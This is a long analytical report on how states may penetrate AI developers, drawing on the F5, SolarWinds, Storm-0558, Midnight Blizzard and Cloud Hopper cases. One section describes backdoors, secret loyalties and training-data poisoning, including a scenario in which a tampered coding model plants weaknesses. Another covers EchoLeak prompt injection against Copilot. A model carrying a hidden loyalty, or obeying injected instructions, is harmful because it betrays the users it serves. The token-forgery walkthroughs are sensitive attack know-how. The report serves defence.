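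Gladstone told Time magazine that it had learned of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property, according to Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Gladstone didn't publicly identify the company or the attacker.

Perrigo also reports that a former OpenAI researcher told them about two weaknesses that could have let a state steal model weights. Someone had reported one of the weaknesses on OpenAI's internal chat system, but it went unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that it wasn't clear what the claims referred to, but that they "appear outdated" and didn't reflect its current security. This reply addresses current weaknesses better than past intrusions, because a state that used one of the weaknesses before OpenAI fixed it could have set up other ways in and stayed.

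Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs the research group Palisade Research, made a more modest claim in February 2024. Ladish argued that states would be able to steal weights and other crucial secrets unless something changed, then added, "I expect it has already happened". This was an informed judgment, and Ladish didn't cite a particular theft. Marc Andreessen's assumption that American labs are "fully penetrated" carries less weight.

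Gladstone's claim is also stronger than Ladish's, because it requires China to be inside every leading developer, while Ladish's would be true if one state had robbed one company once. If there were five such developers, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being penetrated, the chance that at least one was penetrated would be about 97 per cent, but the chance that all five were would be only about 3 per cent. The real chances are probably correlated, because a state that can break into one developer can use similar methods on the others. That brings the two figures closer, but it is still much harder to establish that every developer is penetrated than that at least one is.

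### What developers' precautions reveal

Anthropic hired 33 people for counter-intelligence work in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to the workforce data company Revelio Labs. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine in 2025. Ma reports that most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

The jobs have also become more specialised. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience. It now wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community to watch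 for risks among its own staff.

A developer would hire people like this if it had found a spy, or if it had only read about spies elsewhere. Anthropic's hiring was already rising in 2025, so the scandals of autumn 2026 can't explain all of it. The companies have also grown quickly, and Revelio's counts don't show how much of the increase comes from that growth.

In a filing with the US securities regulator before its November 2026 stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it had been, and expected to go on being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Companies list many hypothetical dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this sentence also describes something that has happened. The sentence doesn't show whether any of the applicants got a job or worked for a state.

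Such applicants have been hired elsewhere, including the North Korean workers in Mandiant's 2025 cases. The employer issues them a laptop and a working account, which gives them a foothold in the network that a firewall would not block.

### From "could be" to "is"

The evidence that states could get into AI developers' networks is much stronger than the evidence that they have. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people familiar with recent security reviews told the Financial Times that both companies were at or just below RAND's SL3, which is too low to stop capable states. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly told Time that criminals had already stolen intellectual property from Nvidia and that China's intelligence services are far more capable.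 The security start-up Cathedral also got into some of Anthropic's business systems in October 2026.

A vulnerable company is penetrated now only if a state has also chosen to attack it, succeeded and kept its access. Lohn thinks China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently. Its government blocks American AI services and has held back from buying American chips, and its companies compete mainly by offering cheap models that are good enough. The incentive has grown as models have become useful for hacking, especially since Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model. China would have to steal that model to find out what it can do. If Lohn is right, China may have started trying hard later than Gladstone's account implies, and an intruder would have had less time to establish itself.

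Breaking into a young company with ordinary security takes a major intelligence service very little effort, so it might do it just to keep its options open. It is therefore quite plausible that at least one state has broken into at least one frontier developer at some point. It is harder to judge whether an intruder is there today, because access gained in 2023 may have lapsed.

Chinese models that resemble American ones wouldn't show whether developers' networks have been penetrated either. Feith notes that the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of accounts to copy American models' abilities by training on their answers. This technique, called distillation, can reproduce much of what a model does without anyone entering the developer's network.

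The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that AI developers have not been penetrated. Intruders who stay hidden give the company nothing to report, and a company that finds them may keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the forum breach for more than a year. Lohn calls the incident-reporting rules in California's and New York's AI laws "generic".

Most of the targets in leaked NSA records don't appear in public reports of attacks. Ladish argues from this that most state attacks are never detected, but some of the targets may have found the intruders without disclosing it, and others may never have lost anything.

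The lack of reported intrusions is slight evidence that developers have not been penetrated, because some breaches do become public. The forum breach did, and AI companies have many current and former employees who talk to journalists. The lack of reports is not a sign that the intruders are especially skilled. If finding intrusions proved Gladstone right and finding none proved only that China was good at hiding, no evidence could count against the claim.

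Anthropic's silence about intrusions should be a little more informative now that its shares are publicly traded. American rules generally require listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material (important to investors), although the government can delay disclosure on national security grounds. Filings still won't include intrusions the company hasn't detected.

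## What can an intruder gain before any valuable model exists?

An early intruder in an AI developer's network can copy unpublished methods, source code, plans, passwords and staff members' private correspondence. A state that did this in 2023 would still have the copies, even if it has since lost its access. An intruder can also alter files that the developer will later use. Some of these gains become worthless within weeks, while others become useful only once a valuable model exists.

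### Algorithmic secrets

Algorithmic secrets are the hardest of these assets to secure. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but its researchers need the methods to do their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists in code, in an internal document and in its inventors' heads. A thief can copy the code, steal the document or get an inventor to talk. Methods also appear in slides for managers and on researchers' own machines, and an internal coding assistant may reveal one to an employee who isn't supposed to see it. Most of these places are on the ordinary office network, so an early intruder may not need to go beyond it.

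A thief who steals a training method can use it to improve every model they train afterwards, while stolen weights give them only one working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that had obtained the technique before its inventors published it could have made each of its own later models more useful, even though it would have gained no model from the theft.

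A method stops giving an advantage when a better one replaces it or other researchers discover it. RAND's historical figure is that the necessary computing power halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which gives a rough idea of how fast better methods arrive. Newer estimates of the pace are often higher and very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about tenfold, but it uses very little data, and its individual estimates range from twofold to 400-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a lower range of two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study.

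These figures may reflect better data or a few big changes rather than a steady flow of clever ideas. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The other was a new balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefit of such changes grows with scale. In one comparison that Ho reproduces, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in a very small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. The experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of large models, so the evidence for those models is an extrapolation.

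If that explanation is right, most of the small tricks an intruder copies will be worth little, but one or two could stay valuable for years. The new balance between model size and data can be explained in a sentence, but a thief would need a very large cluster to get the full benefit. If better data matters more, the thief would also want the datasets, which are far bulkier than an idea and easier to notice leaving the network.

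### Source code and the F5 breach

Source code helps an intruder find flaws that outsiders can't see. This risk became an emergency for customers of F5, a Seattle company whose BIG-IP products direct and secure network traffic for many large organisations. F5 described the intrusion in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator dated 15 October. The company had learned on 9 August that state hackers were in its systems, and found that they had long had access to the places where its engineers develop BIG-IP and store technical knowledge. The hackers took part of the BIG-IP source code, information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was still working on, and details of how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment.

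According to Claims Journal (2025), people whom F5 had briefed said the hackers entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed against the company's advice to customers. The hackers then did almost nothing for more than a year, a common way to wait for a victim's logs to expire. The people briefed also said the hackers worked for the Chinese state and used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor found at other technology companies. A Chinese official called the accusation groundless.

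CISA issued an emergency directive on the day F5 disclosed the breach. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes its warning that the stolen code could help the hackers find unknown flaws and build attacks on them. CISA considered this an "imminent threat" to federal networks and set a one-week deadline for installing F5's updates. The breach made customers easier to attack, even if their own networks had been secure, because an intruder had spent nearly two years inside their supplier.

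F5 initially believed that attackers could use one of the flaws it fixed that October only to disrupt a device. In March 2026 it learned that they could also run their own code on one, and CISA warned that attackers were already doing so, as reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026). The October fix worked, so customers who installed it quickly may have escaped. Nobody has publicly linked these attacks to the stolen files, and other hackers could have found the flaw by studying the fix. The F5 case shows that stolen code creates a danger serious enough for an emergency response, but it doesn't show that the code led to a particular break-in.

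The BRICKSTORM hackers seem to search stolen code for new flaws, Doug Bienstock of Google told Assured Intelligence (2025). At an AI developer, the most useful code to steal would be for the internal systems that schedule training runs, move data and control access. Intruders would later use any flaws they found in it against the developer itself.

Stolen code becomes outdated as engineers rewrite the original, but the thief can search the copy for flaws with each new AI model without the developer noticing. The developer can use the same models to search its current code, so the stolen copy helps only with flaws that the developer has missed or hasn't yet fixed.

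### Plans, passwords and people

An intruder's map of the office network goes out of date as the company grows, but until then it may be better than the company's own. Yoder and colleagues advise companies hunting for BRICKSTORM to begin by listing all their network appliances, including any that staff were supposed to retire but never switched off. An intruder who has found such a device knows a way in that the security team has forgotten.

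Stolen plans for a future cluster become more useful once it is built. Strong defences take so long to build that staff will be writing about them on today's network, where an intruder can read what they write. They can also use a list of suppliers to choose which other companies to break into. At the highest level of RAND's framework, each compartment (a group of secrets with its own authorised staff) buys its equipment through separate channels, in case an attacker has compromised some of the suppliers. An attacker who knows all the channels has a better chance of compromising the right one.

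The F5 hackers took something similar when they copied customers' set-up details. These details could help an attacker tailor an attack to a particular customer, according to heise online's *Data theft at network provider F5*.

Passwords can be the most powerful of these gains and also the quickest to expire. In at least two of the BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders copied entire servers that held a company's account directory, login system or stored passwords. In another, Yoder and colleagues found traces consistent with a tool that automatically extracts everything in a company's password vault. A thorough reset makes stolen passwords useless, but resets can miss some, such as those that engineers have written into scripts. Stolen signing keys also survive a password reset, and an intruder may be able to use them to forge proof of identity until the company replaces them.

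Information about staff stays useful longer than a stolen password, which can be reset. An employee's mailbox can reveal debts, a grievance, a secret relationship or a family member whom a foreign government could threaten. This information can also become more valuable, because a junior engineer whose mail the intruder reads in the first year may be running part of the secure project by the third. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery, extortion and seduction among the ways to obtain algorithmic secrets, and the experts at their workshop consistently ranked human intelligence as the most important threat. However, the list describes what is feasible and doesn't count actual cases, and the workshop had only 20 participants.

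An intruder who reads hiring plans could also help their government place a candidate. RAND's fourth security level limits the damage by dividing secrets into compartments, so that one planted employee can reach only one of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such employees remain difficult to detect. Only the fifth level includes government-style vetting.

### Tampering before anyone checks

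Besides copying things, an intruder can change them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines an AI system's integrity as its freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. It divides attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, and subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker.

A subverted model might have a political slant, which ordinary testing would probably reveal. It might instead have a backdoor, here meaning a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. The most serious possibility is a secret loyalty, where the model serves the attacker's interests in many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time weren't capable enough for this but that later ones might soon be.

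Their paper opens with an invented scenario set in late 2028. Chinese operatives steal the passwords of several engineers at an AI company, establish lasting access and get tampered material into the training data of a coding model. The finished model adds subtle weaknesses to software when it recognises that it is working for Americans, and the company discovers this only nine months later. The attack needs only a small amount of tampered material and does not require stealing the model's weights.

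Tampered training data is hard to find afterwards. A malicious change to ordinary software leaves altered instructions that a reviewer or security tool can spot, but training spreads the effect of bad data through the model's weights. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in models of very different sizes with just 250 documents. The largest model had 13 billion parameters (learned numbers), which is small compared with leading models.

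An attacker doesn't always need a foothold to poison training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. With a foothold, an attacker can also learn how the developer checks its data and may be able to access data that has already passed those checks.

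An intruder who tampers with files early may evade integrity checks introduced later. A common check records a digital fingerprint of each approved file and raises an alarm if the file changes. If the intruder alters a file in the first year and the company introduces fingerprints in the third, the check will treat the altered version as the approved one. The same can happen with a dataset that engineers reuse from one model to the next.

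But tampering three years ahead is also risky, because the intruder can't know which code and data will survive until the important training run, and each altered file is evidence that somebody may find. The hackers who broke into F5 had long access to its development systems, yet F5 found no sign that they had changed its source code or the process that turns code into finished products, and outside security firms agreed. Attackers who exploited the BIG-IP flaw in customers' devices did tamper with software. Help Net Security reports that they interfered with the program that checks whether the device's software is intact. They failed to alter the second copy of the system, which the device starts from after an upgrade, so upgrading undid the change.

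A state that hopes to steal a model has a reason not to sabotage it, because the copy it stole would be damaged too. Banerjee and Aarne thought sabotage was unlikely at the capability levels of the time but plausible once AI becomes central to weapons.

### An intruder removed after one year

Suppose an intruder enters a developer's network three years before a key training run. After a year the company finds the intruder, replaces the affected machines and resets every password it knows about. The run begins two years later.

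If efficiency keeps doubling every eight months, it will double three times in those two years. A thief who relied only on the stolen methods would need eight times as much computing power as the developer to get the same result. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, the thief would need 100 times as much. The real gap would probably be smaller, because the thief's own researchers would also make progress and could read what other companies publish.

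The developer will also remove individual flaws that appear in the stolen code, but the intruder may need only one. Suppose the code contains ten useful flaws and the developer removes 60 per cent of those remaining each year. Each flaw then has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent chance of surviving the two years until the run. If the flaws survive independently of one another, the chance that at least one is left is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83 per cent. If all ten are in one system that the developer either keeps or replaces as a whole, the chance is 16 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why replacing whole systems can help more than fixing flaws one at a time.

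| What the intruder took or changed | Value at the training run | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minor training tricks | Little or none | Better methods have replaced them |
| A major unpublished method | Possibly high | Nobody else may have found it, but the thief needs enough computing power |
| Source code | Moderate | A few flaws may remain |
| Map of the old office network | Little | The company has changed much of the network |
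| Plans and supplier list for the new cluster | High | The company has now built what they describe |
| Passwords | None, except any that the reset missed | The company has changed them |
| Signing keys | High if still valid, otherwise none | A password reset may not replace them |
| Personal details of staff | High | Many of the same people work there, some in more senior jobs |
| Altered code or data | None if discarded, very high if it reaches the run undetected | The company may have reused it |

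The company can further reduce several of these values by choosing another supplier, redesigning part of the cluster or discarding old datasets. To do so efficiently, it has to know what the intruder saw. F5 could at least examine the stolen files and warn the customers they described. A developer whose logs had expired, like those of many BRICKSTORM victims, might not know whether anyone had read the plans for its new cluster. It would then have to decide whether to pay for a redesign it might not need.

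## How do intruders keep access through the login system?

An intruder who controls how a company checks identities can return without leaving a hidden program on any machine. Staff at most companies reach their email, code and cloud servers through one central login, so a stolen signing key can give access to all of them. An application with too many permissions can do similar damage. Russian and Chinese state hackers have used these methods against US government departments, and the Russian hackers have also used them against Microsoft.

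### Single sign-on

With single sign-on, staff prove who they are once, to the identity provider, and other systems accept its word. Reiner (2017), in *Golden SAML*, describes how this works under SAML, a common standard for passing proof of identity between systems:

1. An engineer opens an application, such as the control panel for the company's cloud servers.
2. The application redirects the engineer's browser to the identity provider.
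3. The identity provider checks the engineer's password and usually a second factor, such as a code on a phone. It then issues a signed token stating who the engineer is and what they may do, and returns it through the browser.
4. The application checks the signature and lets the engineer in.

The signature depends on two mathematically linked keys. The identity provider keeps the private key, which makes signatures. The applications have the public key, which can check a signature but can't make one. A valid signature in step 4 shows that somebody used the private key on this exact token, but not that step 3 ever happened.

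Anyone who copies the private key can therefore skip the first three steps. They write a token that names an administrator, sign it and present it to the application. They need no password or second factor, because only the identity provider checks those. According to Reiner, the forger can choose the user, the permissions and how long the token stays valid, all from a computer outside the company. Some applications even admit a user who doesn't exist.

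A stolen signing key survives a password reset because a new password only affects what the identity provider accepts in step 3.

Stealing a single token is less useful than stealing the key. The thief gets one user's access, and only until the token expires.

### Golden SAML and the SolarWinds campaign

Reiner, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, named this kind of forgery Golden SAML in November 2017. It doesn't exploit a software flaw, but the attacker must first control the account that runs the target company's sign-on server in order to copy the private key. Golden SAML therefore helps attackers who are already inside a network to spread and to keep their access, which can last even after the server is cleaned up.

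Attackers were already using the technique by 2017, according to an NSA advisory quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*. Its best-known use came in 2020, after Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had planted malicious code in SolarWinds' network-management software. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* explains that the SVR stole signing keys from some victims and forged tokens to get from their office networks into their Microsoft cloud accounts. The SVR also sometimes added its own identity provider to a victim's cloud settings, so a victim that replaced its signing key would still have accepted tokens signed with the SVR's key.

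NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) stressed that none of this showed a weakness in the design of SAML or single sign-on. Their security depends on the machines that check identities and sign tokens, so even a well-defended application is only as secure as the sign-on server it relies on.

A genuine login leaves a record at the identity provider and another at the application, while a login with a forged token leaves one only at the application. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* therefore advises looking for application logins with no matching record at the identity provider. This requires both sets of logs for the same dates. Microsoft's standard licences kept cloud audit records for 90 days and its more expensive ones kept them for a year. Customers who upgraded after an attack couldn't recover the older records.

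Copying the key may also leave a record on the sign-on server, but if the intruder waits a year or two to use the key, that record may have expired by then.

Replacing the key ends the access if the company does it properly. In recovery advice from December 2020, Microsoft warned that replacing it once can leave the old key working, because the system gives applications a grace period to switch to the new one. The company must first remove the intruder from the sign-on server, or the intruder can copy the new key. It then has to replace the key, force out the old one, update the cloud service and cancel the login tokens it has already issued. Microsoft's safest option was to cut the link between the office login servers and the cloud during the cleanup.

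Organizations can prevent the theft by keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens internally without releasing the key. Wavestone's *Decoding cyberark’s “golden SAML” attack* excludes systems that use such modules from those at risk. An intruder who controls the server might still get the module to sign false tokens, but would lose that ability once removed from the server.

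Moving the login system to a cloud provider doesn't entirely solve the problem. The security company Semperis (2024) described a variant of the attack, called Silver SAML, that could work against applications using a cloud identity provider such as Microsoft's Entra ID.

The US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 and told it to investigate the SolarWinds attack first. ProPublica reports that the Board never did, for reasons that remain unclear. The Board did investigate a later attack in which Chinese hackers used forged tokens.

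### Storm-0558 and the 2016 key

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it didn't need a foothold in the victims' own networks.

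Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. But staff were replacing consumer keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them after a major cloud outage linked to the procedure. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

The key should have worked only on consumer accounts. However, Microsoft had begun to publish the public keys for consumer and business accounts in one place, and it hadn't properly updated its token-checking software to distinguish between them. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, which gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any account on the service.

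The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for a premium log of mailbox access and written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual activity. Few if any other victims had bought the log. Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into devices, and took ten days to realise that they were forging tokens.

After Microsoft revoked the key, the group almost immediately started phishing the people whose mailboxes it could no longer access. Revoking the key helped investigators because Microsoft's own systems no longer used it, so any token signed with it had to be a forgery.

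The Board concluded that Microsoft didn't know how or when the group got the key, and that it lacked the logs to find out. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including one in which the hackers had a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked into a file saved when a program crashed, and that the group had taken it from there through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash file containing the key, but didn't correct its statement until March 2024.

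The engineer's account was real, though. They had worked for Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised their device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer a company login, which let the group into its network between April and August 2021. The group searched there for documents about identity systems.

If the group also took the key in the 2021 intrusion, it held the key for about two years before the known attack, which would make this a case of pre-positioning. Microsoft connects the two intrusions mainly because it knows of no other break-in by the group. That is weak evidence, because hackers who are good at hiding could have broken in at other times without Microsoft noticing. Even if the group didn't take the key in 2021, the intrusion is a useful warning, because an AI developer that buys a start-up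 could bring in an intruder in the same way.

The Board recommended several defences that other cloud companies already used:

- **Automatic key replacement**, perhaps monthly, so that a stolen key soon stops working.
- **Isolated key storage**, in hardware modules where possible. The Board accepted that these may not be practical at the largest scale.
- **Separate keys for each customer**, so that one theft doesn't expose everyone.
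- **A record of every token issued.** Google uses this for much of its own identity system. A forged token fails because it isn't in the database, even if its signature is valid. The method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's login.
- **Tokens tied to one session or request**, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere.

It also wanted cloud companies to keep access logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. With such logs, Microsoft might have been able to explain the theft.

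### How often to replace a key

A simple model shows how much regular replacement can achieve. Suppose that each new key locks the intruders out until they steal it, which takes them six months on average, with the same chance of success every day. That is a rate of λ = 2 thefts a year. If the company replaces its key every *R* years, the share of time for which the intruders hold a working key is

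1 − (1 − e^(−λ*R*))/(λ*R*).

The answer is about 93 per cent for a key that lasts seven years, like Microsoft's. Replacing the key every year reduces it to 57 per cent, and replacing it every month reduces it to 8 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and the model fails if the intruders still control the sign-on server, because they could copy each new key on the day it appeared. Even monthly replacement would then achieve almost nothing. Frequent replacement works best against thieves who took a key and left, or who lost their other access. A key stolen in an AI developer's early years needn't threaten an AI model trained later if the company has replaced the key and secured the server.

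Replacing keys also doesn't help if a service fails to check tokens properly. In 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that an old Microsoft service didn't check which customer's directory certain internal tokens came from. An attacker could have used such a token from their own test account to become an administrator at almost any organisation using Entra ID, without a stolen key or prior access to that organisation. Mollema reported the flaw in July, and Microsoft fixed it within days and found no sign that anyone had abused it.

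### Midnight Blizzard and a forgotten test application

Applications can have permissions of their own. A calendar tool may need to read staff diaries, for example, and a backup service may need every file. Many companies grant this access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user or administrator consent to an application's access without giving it a password. The application then uses its own secret to get access tokens. Some permissions let it act when no user is logged in, so there is nobody to ask for a second factor.

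The SVR used such permissions to read the email of Microsoft's senior leaders. Microsoft (2024) announced in January that the group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard, had broken in during late November 2023 by password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts. The account it entered belonged to an old test environment and had no second factor.

According to Microsoft's technical account, the hackers then found an old test application that still had powerful access to the company's main corporate environment. They created more applications, along with a new user account to approve them, and used the old application to give the new ones access to mailboxes. They then read the email of some senior leaders and of staff in the security and legal teams. At first they were looking for what Microsoft knew about them.

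This method needs much less initial access than Golden SAML. The hackers started with one weak test account, although they were lucky that they could reach an over-privileged application. Once they had applications of their own, changing the test account's password would not have locked them out.

The hackers' actions did leave records. A company can log when someone creates an application, adds a secret to it or approves new permissions. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began, and traced it through records of how applications were reading email. Searching for suspicious network addresses did little to help because the hackers had routed their traffic through home internet connections.

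A security team that looks only for unfamiliar applications could miss an intruder who uses existing ones. CISA found that in the SolarWinds campaign, the SVR sometimes added its own secret to an application the victim already used. The SVR also briefly created applications to change the permissions of existing ones, and in some cases may have done this to disguise the connection.

To end the access, a company has to remove the malicious applications, the permissions they hold, and any secrets or user accounts the attackers added. It should also check older applications, since Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft's corporate email through a legitimate one. For applications that need email, Microsoft advises limiting access to particular mailboxes.

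Stolen email can still do harm after a complete clean-up of the applications. In January, Microsoft had seen no evidence that the hackers had reached source code, customer systems or AI systems. Seven weeks later, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers were using information from the emails to get into some of its source-code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, and the company was warning those customers as it found the secrets. The hackers had also increased their password spraying as much as tenfold between January and February.

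An AI developer should expect the same if its email is stolen, and may need to search years of messages for passwords and access keys engineers sent each other.

### Which remedy ends which access

The remedies aren't interchangeable, so a company that knows an intruder was in its login system, but not what they took, may need all of them.

| What the intruder has | Password change | Shorter token lifetimes | Signing-key replacement | Removal of application permissions |
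|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's password | Ends it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A copied login token | May leave it working until it expires | Ends it sooner | Ends it once systems reject the old key | No effect, unless an application owns the token |
| A copied signing key | No effect | Little effect, since the intruder can sign new tokens | Ends it | No effect |
| An application's secret | No effect | Little effect, since the secret can obtain new tokens | No effect | Ends it |

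The table assumes that the intruder has only one of these. But an intruder may use a forged token to add a secret to an application, as the SVR did, and replacing the signing key would then not remove their access. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told the most seriously affected agencies to proceed as if the attackers had the highest level of administrator access, unless the agencies could confirm that all activity on their accounts was innocent.

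### Stolen application tokens in 2025

After the Microsoft attack, the BRICKSTORM hackers also used application permissions to spy on their victims. They read email through applications that were allowed to open any mailbox, and one of the permissions they used was the same one Midnight Blizzard had used.

A separate campaign showed that one supplier's tokens can expose many companies. Drift, a chat tool owned by the software company Salesloft, connected to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where businesses keep sales and support records. Google reported that hackers stole Drift's OAuth tokens and used them to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. The campaign may have affected more than 700 organisations, including security companies such as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks.

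The customers' passwords and second factors didn't stop the hackers, because Salesforce accepted the tokens as belonging to an approved application. The hackers searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud access keys that they could use elsewhere. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

Salesloft later said that the intruders had been in its account on GitHub, a code storage service, from March to June, and had then entered Drift's cloud environment and taken the tokens. So they had access to the supplier's systems about five months before the main theft. Google didn't attribute the campaign to a state, and the hackers may have wanted money. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, which ended the access the tokens gave the intruders but also cut off legitimate customers.

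### AI agents with standing permissions

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, give companies many more permissions to track. An agent that repairs failed training runs overnight may need access to code, logs and the computing cluster. It can't wait for an engineer to wake up and approve a login on a phone, so the company gives it a token or secret that works without that approval.

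Suppose a developer has 400 staff, each running three agents, and each agent has access to four systems. The developer then has 400 × 3 × 4 = 4,800 permissions to manage. If staff forget to remove 1 per cent of them when a project ends, 48 are left for an intruder to find, and the hackers who broke into Microsoft needed only one old application.

Agents also make unusual behaviour harder to recognise. The State Department's alert worked because staff had recorded which applications normally read which mailboxes. But a research agent might open 50 files one day and 5,000 the next because its task has changed. An intruder using the agent's token could copy much of the code without doing anything obviously unusual.

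An attacker can sometimes misuse an agent's permissions without stealing a token. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page that the model will read. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that allowed prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work email and files. A single email could have caused Copilot to send confidential information to an attacker, even if the user never clicked anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers. An attacker who exploits such a flaw doesn't have to log in, so replacing keys and tokens wouldn't stop the attack.

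A developer can limit the damage by giving each agent its own identity, access only to the files its task requires, and tokens that expire when the task ends. Tying tokens to a particular machine would also make stolen ones harder to use. Short lifetimes are less effective if the agent can renew its own access. Many OAuth systems issue a short-lived access token along with a longer-lasting refresh token that obtains new ones, so a thief who steals the refresh token can keep renewing access too.

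An agent that works for a week therefore needs either a credential that lasts a week, which is convenient for an intruder, or a person who regularly approves its access, which slows down the research. The choice matters most for agents that can reach the training cluster, particularly if the cluster's enclave still uses the company's ordinary login.

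## How do outside IT and cloud providers become a way in?

Many companies give outside firms administrator accounts and permanent connections to their networks, so an intruder who breaks into one of those firms doesn't have to steal access from the company's own staff. A managed service provider may have this access to hundreds of clients. In Operation Cloud Hopper, Chinese hackers used such providers for years to reach their clients, and they kept returning to one provider after its security team had removed them. AI developers also depend on outside firms, and hackers broke into several of their suppliers in 2025 and 2026.

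### Why a provider is worth a long operation

*Operation Cloud Hopper*, an April 2017 report by the consulting firm PwC UK and the defence company BAE Systems, calls managed service providers a "high-payoff target" for spies. The providers have access to their clients' networks and often store client data on their own machines, and one break-in could give spies access to thousands of clients.

Suppose a state would pay $1 million to break into each of five companies that all use the same provider. It could instead spend up to $5 million breaking into the provider and be no worse off, and it would get access to the provider's other clients at no extra cost. It also doesn't need to know in advance which clients will matter. If a small AI company signs up with the provider next year and becomes important two years later, the intruders may already have a way in.

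A client has trouble noticing intruders who come in through a provider because the provider's own technicians behave in much the same way. The technicians connect from outside, sometimes at night, log in to many machines with powerful accounts, and copy large files for backups. The client can't block all of this activity without also blocking its own IT support.

### Operation Cloud Hopper

PwC and BAE Systems had been helping victims of the campaign since late 2016. They attributed it to the group APT10, which they thought had probably begun targeting providers as early as 2014.

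The group often got in by emailing a provider's employees and tricking them into revealing passwords or installing malware, according to the Reuters investigation *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019). The hackers then stole administrators' passwords and looked for "jump servers", the machines that connect a provider to its clients. With the right password, they could go through a jump server into a client's network as if they were the provider's technicians.

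The intruders took data out the same way. They compressed the files they wanted, sent them to the provider or to another victim's network, and collected them from there. A client looking for large transfers to an unfamiliar foreign server might have seen only a transfer to its own IT company.

PwC UK and BAE Systems found that the group put malware on important servers, which gave it wide access, and on servers doing minor jobs, which gave it a place to stay that administrators rarely checked. It regularly updated the malware on both.

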